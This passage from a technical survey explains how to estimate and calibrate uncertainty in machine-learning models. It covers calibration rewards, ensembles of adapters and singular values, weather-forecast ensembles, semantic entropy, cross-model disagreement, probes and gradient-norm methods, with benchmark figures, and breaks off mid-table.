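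All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they answered questions with solutions that a program could check. It is not yet known whether the gains hold for the largest models, or whether they persist when developers combine the calibration reward with others, such as helpfulness ratings, that might favour a confident tone. A long report or a research plan may be partly right, but RLCR does not produce a separate confidence for each part. Under exact matching, a correct answer in unexpected wording counts as wrong, so the model learns the probability that the program will accept its answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is true.

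RLCR starts from an ordinary pretrained model, which matters for the National Academies' argument about timing. Its reward uses the same answer key as ordinary reinforcement learning, so a developer who first thinks about calibration after pretraining can still use RLCR. The experiment supports including UQ in post-training, at least where a model will face unfamiliar questions, but it is not evidence for or against changing pretraining too.

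### Fine-tuning that keeps early uncertainty

Many organizations adapt a model by supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples with known answers and has no reward to redesign. Models also become overconfident during this kind of training. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked image classifiers and language models during training and found that expected calibration error (ECE) reached its lowest point early, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly.

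Fine-tuning can make a model overconfident even though it normally uses the same log loss that calibrates models in pretraining. The likely reason is that a fine-tuning dataset is small and the model goes through it several times. Once the model gets nearly all of those examples right, raising its confidence towards 100% keeps reducing the loss. The model then remains highly confident on new questions, where its accuracy is lower.

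Xie and colleagues use the early model as an anchor. They first train as usual, measure ECE on separate validation questions, and freeze the copy of the model from the point where calibration was best. The main training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{log}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{early}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary log loss. The second penalizes the model when its predicted probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy, which discourages it from becoming nearly certain about examples that looked doubtful early on. The third keeps the model close to another set of probabilities, based on how similar each example is to the frozen copy's average internal representation of each class. The researchers recommend setting the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.3.

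With Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the method reduced ECE from 17.2% to 3.6%, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.9%. Using a later, more accurate copy as the anchor gave an ECE of 9.7%, which supports the idea that the early copy holds useful information about uncertainty. The improvement also carried over to other questions. After fine-tuning on the easier ARC-Easy, ECE was 12.5% instead of 25.4% on a common-sense test and 9.3% instead of 18.3% on ARC-Challenge, though accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by about two points.

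The new method's margin over other training methods is smaller. The best existing alternative had an ECE of 4.0% on ARC-Challenge, and the gap between the two was within the variation between runs, although the new method did clearly better on a version of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group. The main comparisons also leave out temperature scaling, the standard correction for a finished model, which divides its raw scores by a single number fitted to labelled data, so they cannot show whether changing the training was worthwhile. The experiments cover only image classification and multiple-choice questions, where the model chooses from a fixed list, and the method would need changes to work on free text.

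## How can a model be built to output a range of predictions?

A developer can build a model to output a probability distribution, or train several models and compare their predictions. A distribution from one model mostly reflects randomness in the task. Disagreement between models better indicates what they have not learned, but it can't reveal an error that they all share.

### Heads that output a distribution

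The last part of a network, called the head, turns its internal representation into a prediction. For a quantity such as a melting point, an ordinary head outputs one number. A mean-variance head outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimizes the log loss of a normal distribution, which apart from a constant is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A larger variance reduces the loss from a large error but adds to the loss on every prediction. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error on similar cases, so the head learns where the model tends to be far off. Because the formula divides the error by the variance, training does less to improve cases that the model already fits badly. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes reweighted versions of the loss that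 correct this.

A quantile head makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It outputs a value $q$ that the truth should fall below with probability $\tau$, and its loss is

$$\ell_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

For $\tau = 0.95$, each degree of underestimation adds 19 times as much to the loss as a degree of overestimation, so the expected loss is lowest when 95% of outcomes fall below $q$. Training one output with $\tau = 0.05$ and another with $\tau = 0.95$ gives a 90% range.

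Either head learns its range from the training data, and the loss doesn't control the range for inputs unlike those data. Evidential networks are designed to cover this case in a single pass by outputting a distribution over the class probabilities. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a flower-recognition dataset. It was right 80% of the time but had an ECE of 72%, because its confidence was very low even though most of its answers were correct. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 5%, but accuracy stayed six points below that of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

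### Several plausible models

Bayesian statistics offers a principled way to represent what a model has not learned. Instead of choosing one setting of the weights $w$, it averages the predictions of all settings, each weighted by its probability given the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, so researchers approximate it. In variational inference, they fit a simple distribution, usually a separate normal distribution for each weight, and draw weights from it at prediction time. Storing a mean and a variance for each weight doubles the number of parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples that follow the true distribution more closely, but it needs far more computation.

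Dropout sampling is a simpler method. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. If an engineer leaves it on after training, repeated runs on the same input give different predictions. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) classify this as a post-hoc method in *Torch-Uncertainty*, though it suits only networks trained with dropout. In the experiments by Turkoglu and colleagues, dropout sampling lowered the accuracy of pretrained image models, from 86% to 77% on the flower dataset.

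A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained separately from different random starting points. Averaging their predictions approximates the Bayesian integral. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the standard for judging other methods, because ensembles have consistently done better in independent benchmarks. The usual explanation is that very different weight settings can fit the same data about equally well, and separate training runs find several of them, while dropout and the common variational methods stay close to one. But they also cite Rahaman and Thiery (2021), who found that the advantage of ensembles narrows once each member is calibrated, so a simple correction to a finished model can provide part of the benefit.

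### Separating disagreement from doubt

An ensemble gives a practical version of the entropy formula from the first section. Let $p_m$ be the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar p$ the average over $M$ members. Then

$$H[\bar p] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m] + I.$$

Here $I$ is the members' disagreement, which estimates epistemic uncertainty, while their average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

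Suppose one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) for two possible answers and the other predicts (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member alone has an entropy of

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so disagreement accounts for the other 0.53. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and the total are the same as before, but the disagreement is zero. A user who sees only the average can't tell these cases apart. More training data might settle the first, while in the second both members treat the question as a toss-up.

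When the prediction is a number, the same split uses variances. If one member predicts a melting point of 140 degrees and another predicts 150, each with a variance of 25, the average variance is 25 and the variance of the two means is also 25. The total variance is 50, half of which comes from disagreement between the members.

The entropy split can miss real disagreement when each member's prediction is uncertain. Two members that predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favour different answers, but the split measures their disagreement as only 0.03 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Wimmer and colleagues (2023) for this criticism and review alternatives that compare members in pairs. The most sensitive of these can become unstable because it grows without limit as one member's probability for an answer approaches zero while another's does not.

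### Ensembles of small adapters

Training several foundation models from scratch is rarely affordable, so researchers look for ways to build an ensemble of different models from one pretrained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, which together form an adapter. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 0.4% as many parameters as the matrix. A developer can train several adapters on the same data and combine each with the pretrained model to form one member of the ensemble.

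*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) produces a range of predictions by using five adapters for each of three open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The adapters for each model differ in rank, learning rate, the layers they change and the sample of data they were trained on. The method records the lowest and highest probability that any of a model's adapters gives to each answer, instead of averaging their predictions. It returns a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that remain plausible.

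On CoQA, a set of questions about a passage, the original Gemma-2-9B model's entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79. The entropy of the averaged adapters reached 0.81, and the lowest-probability score reached 0.84. On trivia questions without a passage, the figures were 0.73, 0.78 and 0.83. Some of the gain may come from fine-tuning, which the original model did not have. A Bayesian approximation that drew its samples around a single adapter reached 0.82 on CoQA and 0.79 on trivia, slightly better than the entropy of the five averaged adapters, but its ECE on CoQA was 0.28, compared with 0.08 for the averaged adapters.

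The range of predictions across adapters was most useful when the evidence was bad. When the researchers replaced the CoQA passages with wrong ones, the Gemma system gave a definite answer to 4% of questions, down from 48%.

A design that needs even less computation trains several output heads on one shared network. Gillis and Trappenberg consider it an open question how different the heads can remain, since they all use the same internal representation. In a comparison that Turkoglu and colleagues compiled for LLaMA-2-7B on the science test ARC-Easy, a five-member ensemble of this kind had an accuracy of 72.0%, against 84.7% for one ordinary fine-tuned model, perhaps because training only the last layer left the rest of the network unadapted to the task.

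### Singular value ensembles

Turkoglu and colleagues reduce the number of new parameters further by changing only how strongly a pretrained network uses the patterns it has already learned. Their method relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term measures how much of the direction $v_i$ is present in the input, multiplies it by a strength $\sigma_i$, and adds that amount of the direction $u_i$ to the output. The method has four steps:

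1. Decompose the weight matrices of the pretrained model and freeze all the directions.
2. Give each member its own copy of the strengths, multiplied by random factors that typically differ from 1 by about 1%. Each member also has its own classification head and its own bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output.
3. Train all members together on the new task. The small initial differences and the random order of the data lead them to different strengths.
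4. Run each new input through every member, average the predictions and measure the disagreement.

The ensemble adds few parameters because a square matrix with $d$ rows has $d^2$ weights but only $d$ strengths. Sixteen members add about 0.2% to the parameters of LLaMA-2-7B. Eight members add 1.0% to BERT, a much smaller language model, compared with 10% for an ensemble of adapters. This saves only storage, since each member still needs its own pass through the network.

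The random factors have to be small but not zero. Without them, all members stay identical, so their predictions never differ. But raising the typical difference from 1% to 10% lowered accuracy on the flower dataset from 95% to 76%.

The table gives accuracy and ECE, both in percent. The image ensembles have 4 members each. On ARC-Easy, the deep ensemble has 3 members, the adapter ensemble 5 and the singular value ensemble 16.

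| Method | Flowers | CIFAR-100 (objects) | Oxford Pets | ARC-Easy (LLaMA-2-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3 / 3.9 | 82.1 / 6.2 | 81.4 / 8.6 | 84.7 / 13.4 |
| One model, strengths only | 91.8 / 1.8 | 82.6 / 1.1 | 87.2 / 1.9 | 83.2 / 12.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5 / 0.9 | 85.4 / 3.9 | 89.2 / 13.3 | 85.8 / 9.9 |
| Adapter ensemble | 94.6 / 1.1 | 88.2 / 1.1 | 86.1 / 9.0 | 86.0 / 9.0 |
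| Singular value ensemble | 95.4 / 1.0 | 85.6 / 2.1 | 90.1 / 2.2 | 85.8 / 3.8 |

Much of the improvement on images comes from restricting what fine-tuning can change. On CIFAR-100 and Oxford Pets, a single model with retrained strengths was slightly better calibrated than the whole ensemble, though less accurate. On ARC-Easy, by contrast, ensembling cut ECE from 12.1% to 3.8%. The ensemble's larger number of members doesn't explain its lead over the other ensembles, since four members already reached 5.8%. However, most of the ARC-Easy figures for competing methods come from earlier papers, and the main comparisons apply temperature scaling only to the evidential network, so an ordinary fine-tuned model with that correction might have come closer to the ensemble's calibration.

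Deep ensembles can also be underconfident, as the result on Oxford Pets shows. Accuracy there was 89.2%, so overconfidence can account for at most 10.8 points of the 13.3% ECE, and the rest must come from underconfidence. Training on this dataset was very short, which may have kept confidence low, and averaging members that disagree lowers it further.

Members of the singular value ensemble disagree much less than those of a deep ensemble, but their disagreement is about as useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Turkoglu and colleagues trained both ensembles on CIFAR-100 and then showed them images from another dataset, CIFAR-10. Average disagreement rose from 0.007 to 0.026 in the singular value ensemble and from 0.110 to 0.354 in the deep ensemble. Both separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of about 0.83. An engineer who replaced one ensemble with the other would still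 have to set a new threshold for flagging unfamiliar images, because the disagreement values differ in scale.

The method also needs a good pretrained model. With random initial weights, it did worse than the alternatives on CIFAR-100, and its advantage grew with the quality of pretraining. Like the calibration reward RLCR, it is a built-in method that developers can add after pretraining.

### Tabular models that learn to predict distributions

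TabPFN, a foundation model for tables of data, is pretrained on millions of artificial datasets to predict the distribution of missing values. A user then supplies a table of known cases and the inputs of new ones, and the model outputs a distribution for each new case without further training. Its uncertainty estimates depend on the artificial datasets, which act as its assumptions about what real data look like.

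The established alternative is a Gaussian process. It defines a probability distribution over functions and uses the known cases to narrow it. The user chooses a kernel, a formula for how similar the outputs should be when the inputs are close together. In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared the two, using version 2.5 of TabPFN and default settings for both. They scored 95% ranges from $L$ to $U$ by

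$$(U-L) + 40\,\max(L-y,\,0) + 40\,\max(y-U,\,0),$$

divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes. Lower is better, and a miss costs 40 times its distance from the range.

| Problem | Known cases | Gaussian process | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank function, 10 inputs | 100 | 0.11 | 2.46 |
| Rosenbrock function, 10 inputs | 400 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| Buckling of a structure, 4 inputs | 40 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
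| Buckling of a structure, 4 inputs | 160 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Elevators, real data, 18 inputs | 720 | 1.69 | 1.33 |
| Pumadyn, 32 inputs | 1,280 | 0.95 | 1.14 |

Neither the Gaussian process nor TabPFN was consistently better, and each did better on about half of the artificial test problems. On the buckling problem with 40 cases, the Gaussian process made more accurate point predictions, but its ranges were far too narrow. Nearly all of its score of 1.57 came from true values that fell outside those ranges. TabPFN's ranges were about 15 times wider and rarely missed the true value. On easy problems with little noise, TabPFN was at a disadvantage because its ranges stayed wide when the data justified narrow ones.

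The comparison understates what an expert could achieve with a Gaussian process. Changing the kernel greatly improved the Gaussian process's results on the Rosenbrock function, while adjusting TabPFN's settings made no meaningful difference. A Gaussian process also separates noise in the data from uncertainty about the function, which TabPFN's single distribution does not. Building uncertainty into pretraining gave reasonable ranges with almost no effort from the user, but they were no better than those from a well-chosen traditional model.

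### Weather forecasting as a test

Weather forecasters have used ensembles for three decades. Traditionally, they run a physics simulator many times, each time with slightly different starting conditions and random changes to the simulator. A developer can do something similar with a trained deterministic neural network by perturbing its inputs, or can instead train the network to produce an ensemble.

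Deterministic weather models usually learn by minimizing squared error. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, a forecast of a weak storm in both places has a lower expected squared error than a forecast of a full storm in one. The model therefore learns to blur its predictions, and slightly changing its inputs does not restore the lost detail. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) reports that early ensembles of models trained this way tended to have too little spread.

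The newer models minimize the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution and $y$ is the outcome, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

The score penalizes distance between the forecasts and the outcome and rewards spread among the forecasts. Like the Brier score and log loss, it is a proper scoring rule. For a deterministic forecast, the spread is zero, so the score equals the absolute error.

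Training often uses only two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the loss

$$\frac{|x_1-y| + |x_2-y|}{2} - \frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}.$$

If the forecasts are 18 and 22 degrees and the outcome is 20, the loss is zero. If the outcome is 25, the loss is 3, the distance to the nearer forecast. Making the distribution as wide as possible doesn't minimize the loss, because the model draws both forecasts from it, and both would often land far out on the same side of the outcome.

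If one forecast is exactly right, the two-forecast loss doesn't penalize the other, whatever its value. Lang and colleagues therefore give slightly less credit for spread when training AIFS-CRPS, a weather model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). At each six-hour step, the model receives random noise, which it has learned to turn into realistic variation in the weather. They compared it with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024, using 50 forecasts from each. AIFS-CRPS was better for most variables, by 5% to 20% for many upper-air measurements, though often worse in the stratosphere. It also kept fine detail throughout the forecast, unlike ECMWF's deterministic network.

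AIFS-CRPS has built-in uncertainty, but its forecasts also start from the same perturbed conditions as the physics-based ensemble. These perturbations gave its forecasts too much spread for some variables. ECMWF had tuned them for a simulator with larger errors, and changing their size made the new model more reliable in initial tests. Engineers who add uncertainty through the inputs therefore need to retune it when the model changes.

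Google DeepMind has built two weather models that output a range of forecasts. GenCast starts from noise and refines it into a forecast over many passes. It was the first machine-learning model to clearly outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its successor uses functional generative networks (FGN), which need only one pass per step. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) train four networks separately to represent epistemic uncertainty. To represent aleatoric uncertainty, they give each network 32 random numbers at every step, and the same numbers affect the forecast across the whole globe.

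Because the random numbers are shared, the forecast for one town is consistent with the forecast for the next. The CRPS loss does not require this, since it scores each place separately. A model could give the right chance of rain in every town and still give a poor estimate of the total rainfall in a river basin. In tests on 2023 weather, FGN's CRPS was on average 6.5% lower than GenCast's, and 8.7% lower when forecasts were averaged over wider areas. The spread of its forecasts closely matched their errors at all forecast lengths, up to 15 days.

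FGN is also much larger than GenCast. Each of its four networks has about 180 million parameters, while GenCast has 57 million in total. However, a single smaller FGN network beat GenCast on almost every measure, so neither size nor combining four networks explains most of the gain.

These results favour training for uncertainty, but they don't isolate its effect. Lang and colleagues compare their model with a physics simulator, and Alet and colleagues compare FGN with another model that learned to produce ensembles. A direct test would compare each model with a deterministic network of the same size, run with tuned perturbations to its inputs, on the same days. Both models also forecast weather, which suits this approach unusually well because it has decades of global records, a new outcome to check every few hours, and numerical predictions for which CRPS is easy to calculate. There is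 no equally obvious way to measure how far a language model's answer is from the truth.

### When every member makes the same error

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members differ on it. If two members both give 99% probability to the same wrong answer, the total entropy is 0.08 bits and the disagreement is zero. Foundation models are particularly at risk because ensemble members that share pretrained weights also share the errors those weights produce. Turkoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble can inherit biases from the pretrained model, since it only rescales existing directions.

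Sharing weights can also make ensemble members more alike than they appear. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey cites Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) on BatchEnsemble, which gives each member a small multiplicative change to the shared weights. The members made nearly identical predictions. The survey also cites Kirsch (2025), who found that disagreement can collapse in large models even when their members are nominally independent.

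Agreement among an ensemble's members may reflect shared training rather than knowledge. Manchingal and colleagues' Gemma ensemble committed to an answer on 97% of harmful requests and 38% of harmless ones. For the harmful requests, that answer was always a refusal. Safety training had taught all the adapters to refuse, so their agreement was no evidence about whether a request was safe.

Training each network separately from random weights removes some of these shared errors, but not those that come from the data. FGN's four networks learn from the same weather records. Alet and colleagues left rainfall out of their main results because they doubted the quality of the records they would have to treat as the truth. If those records contain a consistent error, all four networks can learn it and agree with each other. Language models from different developers have less in common, so comparing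 their answers can expose some errors that an ensemble built from one model would miss.

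## What can be estimated from a finished model?

A user who sees only a finished model's text can estimate when the model is likely to be wrong. Token probabilities and internal states provide further signals, some of which require much less computation. With enough labelled examples, the user can correct the scale of almost any of these scores, but this cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

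### What each level of access shows

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called the hidden state. The components of each layer add updates to this list. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. It produces an answer by choosing one token after another. Liang and colleagues treat these stages as four places to observe uncertainty: the component updates, the hidden state, the token probabilities and the meanings of the answers.

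Each stage is derived from the one before, so it can lose information about the model's computation but can't add any. The hidden state is a sum of the components' contributions and doesn't show them separately. The conversion to probabilities discards the hidden state's overall size, so doubling every number in it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording, though Liang and colleagues found that variation in wording was only weakly related to correctness.

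| Access | What the user sees | Possible estimators | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | As many answers as the user samples | Stated confidence, agreement among answers, comparison with other models | The probabilities behind each answer |
| Token probabilities | Also the probabilities of some or all possible tokens | Probability of the answer, probability of "True" | Hidden states and component updates |
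| The weights | Every step of the computation | Probes, gradient norms | Usually the training data |

Customers of a closed interface have the access in the first row, or the second if the provider returns token probabilities.

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it for an answer and the probability that the answer is right. The model generates this probability as text, so it is useful only if the model has learned to describe its own reliability. On TriviaQA, Ou and colleagues found that stated probabilities ranked Qwen3-4B's answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.73. For Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

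One way to correct a model's overstated confidence is to also ask how confident it is in alternative answers. DINCO (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2026), a method included in the survey by Liang and colleagues, has the model generate these alternatives itself. If a model states 90% confidence in each of three mutually exclusive answers, the total is 270%. Dividing each figure by 2.7 gives 33%, which better reflects how little the model has distinguished between the answers.

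### Agreement among sampled answers

If a model has learned a fact well, it should give the same answer each time, whereas guesses should vary. A user can test this by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its tokens. Comparing the exact wording would exaggerate the differences, because "Lyon" and "She comes from Lyon" give the same answer. Semantic entropy avoids this problem in three steps:

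1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning. A second model checks whether each answer implies the other. "Lyon" implies "France", but "France" does not imply "Lyon", so these two belong in different groups.
3. Take the share of answers $p_k$ in each group and compute the entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$.

Suppose a user asks ten times which city a certain chemist comes from. Six answers name Lyon, three name Geneva and one names Turin. The semantic entropy is

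$$H = -0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0 bits, and ten with ten different meanings would give 3.32 bits. If the user had compared exact wording and all ten were worded differently, the result would also have been 3.32 bits, even though most of the answers agreed in meaning.

The entropy describes the question, so it is the same whether the system answers "Lyon" or "Turin". To score one answer, a user can take the share of answers in its group, which is 60% for Lyon. The original version of semantic entropy weights the groups by the probabilities of their answers, which requires access to token probabilities, while counting answers, as in the example, requires only their text.

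Two related measures, Deg and EigV, skip the strict grouping. Deg is the average dissimilarity between two sampled answers. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the ten answers above give

$$1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.54.$$

In practice, the similarity can take any value between 0 and 1, so two answers can partly agree. EigV is a soft count of the different meanings, computed from the eigenvalues of a graph that links similar answers.

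A small sample can miss rare answers, so the measured entropy tends to be too low. If the model gives a certain answer 5% of the time, ten samples have a 60% chance of missing it. Liang and colleagues cite McCabe and colleagues (2026), who found this downward bias in the common versions of semantic entropy and proposed a correction. Taking more samples also reduces the bias.

### When a model repeats its error

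Agreement among samples is misleading if the model has learned something false. If it answers "Lyon" every time, the semantic entropy is zero even if the right answer is Geneva. More samples would only confirm that the model always gives this answer.

Other models may not make the same mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compare a model's answers with those of models from other developers. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two answers from the model under test, $q$ an answer from another model, and $s$ the similarity of two answers. They compute

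$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r,r')] \qquad\text{and}\qquad U_{\text{cross}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r,q)].$$

$U_{\text{self}}$ is Deg. $U_{\text{cross}}$ is the proposed measure of total uncertainty, and the difference $U_{\text{cross}} - U_{\text{self}}$ is the proposed measure of epistemic uncertainty. If the model always answers "Lyon" but only two of eight answers from other models agree, $U_{\text{self}}$ is 0 and $U_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.75.

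They tested the idea on ten tasks with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each estimate used ten answers, all from the model under test for $U_{\text{self}}$ and two from each of the five models for $U_{\text{cross}}$. Averaged across the models, $U_{\text{cross}}$ had the higher AUROC on every task, with gains of 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. Comparing answers across models was especially useful for confident errors. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest $U_{\text{self}}$, the wrong ones differed significantly more from other models' answers than the right ones did.

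The method also helped with two larger commercial models, both now superseded. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Drawing more samples from a single model also raised AUROC. Extra samples give a more precise estimate of the model's variability, but they can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

The benefit for abstention was smaller than the AUROC figures might suggest. When the system withheld the most uncertain 20% of HotpotQA answers, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with $U_{\text{cross}}$ and 66.2% with $U_{\text{self}}$. Used alone, the difference between the two measures was worse for abstention than $U_{\text{self}}$ on seven of the ten tasks.

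Comparing models works best when they give the same right answers but make different mistakes. It is less useful for summaries, because two good summaries of an article can have little in common. Like an ensemble, it also fails when all the models have learned the same falsehood.

### Token probabilities

A user with access to token probabilities can score a single answer without sampling more. The most direct score is the probability of the whole answer, which falls as the answer gets longer and depends on its wording. Ou and colleagues still ranked it highest among the methods that need only one answer.

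A second score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the token "True" when it is shown a question and its own proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true. This probability is more informative than a written "true" or "false", because probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 would usually produce the same word. In some versions, the prompt also includes several other sampled answers. A model that has learned a misconception may still assign a high probability to "True" for an answer that repeats it.

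Either score may rank answers well and still be far too high or too low as a probability. Temperature scaling is the standard correction. Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each option. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With two options and logits of 2 and 0, the first option gets a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 73%. The first option still has the higher probability, so the answer stays the same.

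The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases. Suppose a model has logits of 2 and 0 on each of 100 questions and is right on 73 of them. The average log loss falls from 0.67 at a temperature of 1 to 0.58 at a temperature of 2, which is almost exactly the best temperature. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence. Because the developer fits only one number, a modest set of labelled cases can be enough.

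Temperature scaling changes only how the system computes confidence, and is separate from the use of temperature to control how varied a model's sampled answers are. Users who can see the probabilities of all the options but not the logits can use the logarithms of the probabilities instead, because these differ from the logits by the same constant for every option, which does not affect the result.

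The method suits a fixed list of options, such as test choices or the "True" and "False" of P(True). For free text, the options are all possible strings of tokens, and correcting their probabilities would not give the probability that an answer is correct. Developers can instead fit a curve that maps a score, such as semantic entropy, to the observed share of correct answers.

### Probes on hidden states

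A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state and predicts whether the answer is right. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers, saves the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and token, and labels each answer as right or wrong. A linear probe then learns a weight for each number in $h$, collected in the vector $w$, and a constant $b$. Its output is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top}h + b)}},$$

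a confidence between 0 and 1. The language model itself doesn't change, and the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer.

A probe can be trained without an answer key. Semantic entropy probes, for example, learn to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden state. The developer needs repeated sampling only to create the training data, and afterwards gets an estimate from a single run. However, such a probe also learns the failures of semantic entropy, including its low values when the model repeats the same error across samples.

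To find out how much information a closed interface hides, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were correct. The first classifier used the meanings of the model's main answer and 20 sampled answers. The others added token probabilities, then hidden states, then component updates. The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, on PopQA (factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects), and on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

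| What the classifier could use | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| + component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.036 for one model and by less for the other two. They helped most with confident errors. A customer who can see only text therefore loses less than you might expect from the list of hidden signals, but has to pay for 20 extra answers and label enough cases to train a classifier. The experiment does not show how well hidden states work alone, because every classifier also used information from the sampled answers.

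The established estimators that Liang and colleagues tested mostly did worse than the trained classifier with access to the same kind of signal. These estimators left useful information unused, so better ones could improve results without further access. However, probes can learn patterns that hold only for the type of question in their training data.

### Gradient norms

Hidden states show one run of the model. Gradients show how the result would change if the model's weights were slightly different, which makes them a cheap substitute for an ensemble. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, start from the probability $p(\theta)$ that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to its output. Near the trained weights $\theta^*$, a straight-line approximation gives

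$$p(\theta) \approx p(\theta^*) + g^{\top}(\theta - \theta^*),$$

where the gradient $g$ lists how fast the probability changes with each weight. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix that describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights, the variance of the prediction is

$$\mathrm{Var}[p(\theta)] \approx g^{\top}\Sigma\, g.$$

A matrix with a row and a column for each of several billion weights is far too large to compute, so Grünefeld and colleagues assume that every weight is equally uncertain and that the errors in different weights are unrelated. The variance is then proportional to the squared length of the gradient, $\lVert g\rVert^2$, which they use to estimate epistemic uncertainty. For a toy model with two weights, a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) gives 0.25 and one of (0.03, 0.04) gives 0.0025. The same small shift in the weights would typically move the first prediction ten times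 as far. They estimate aleatoric uncertainty as $p(1-p)$. For longer answers, both estimates use the average token probability.

Treating all weights as equally uncertain is unrealistic, but the usual alternative is to estimate their covariance from data, and outsiders rarely have a model's training data. In a test with a small classifier of newsgroup posts, assuming equal uncertainty ranked cases almost the same way as estimating the covariance from the full training data, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Estimates based on posts from one subject area reached correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 and understated uncertainty about that area. The equal-uncertainty assumption worked less well when a model had to predict a quantity instead of a class.

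The method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and a user needs the weights to compute the gradient. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was 46 to 107 times faster than semantic entropy and the other sampling methods. That comparison leaves out the time to generate the original answer, so the speed-up for a whole request would be smaller.

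Its accuracy was mixed. The table shows average AUROC for four language models.

| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
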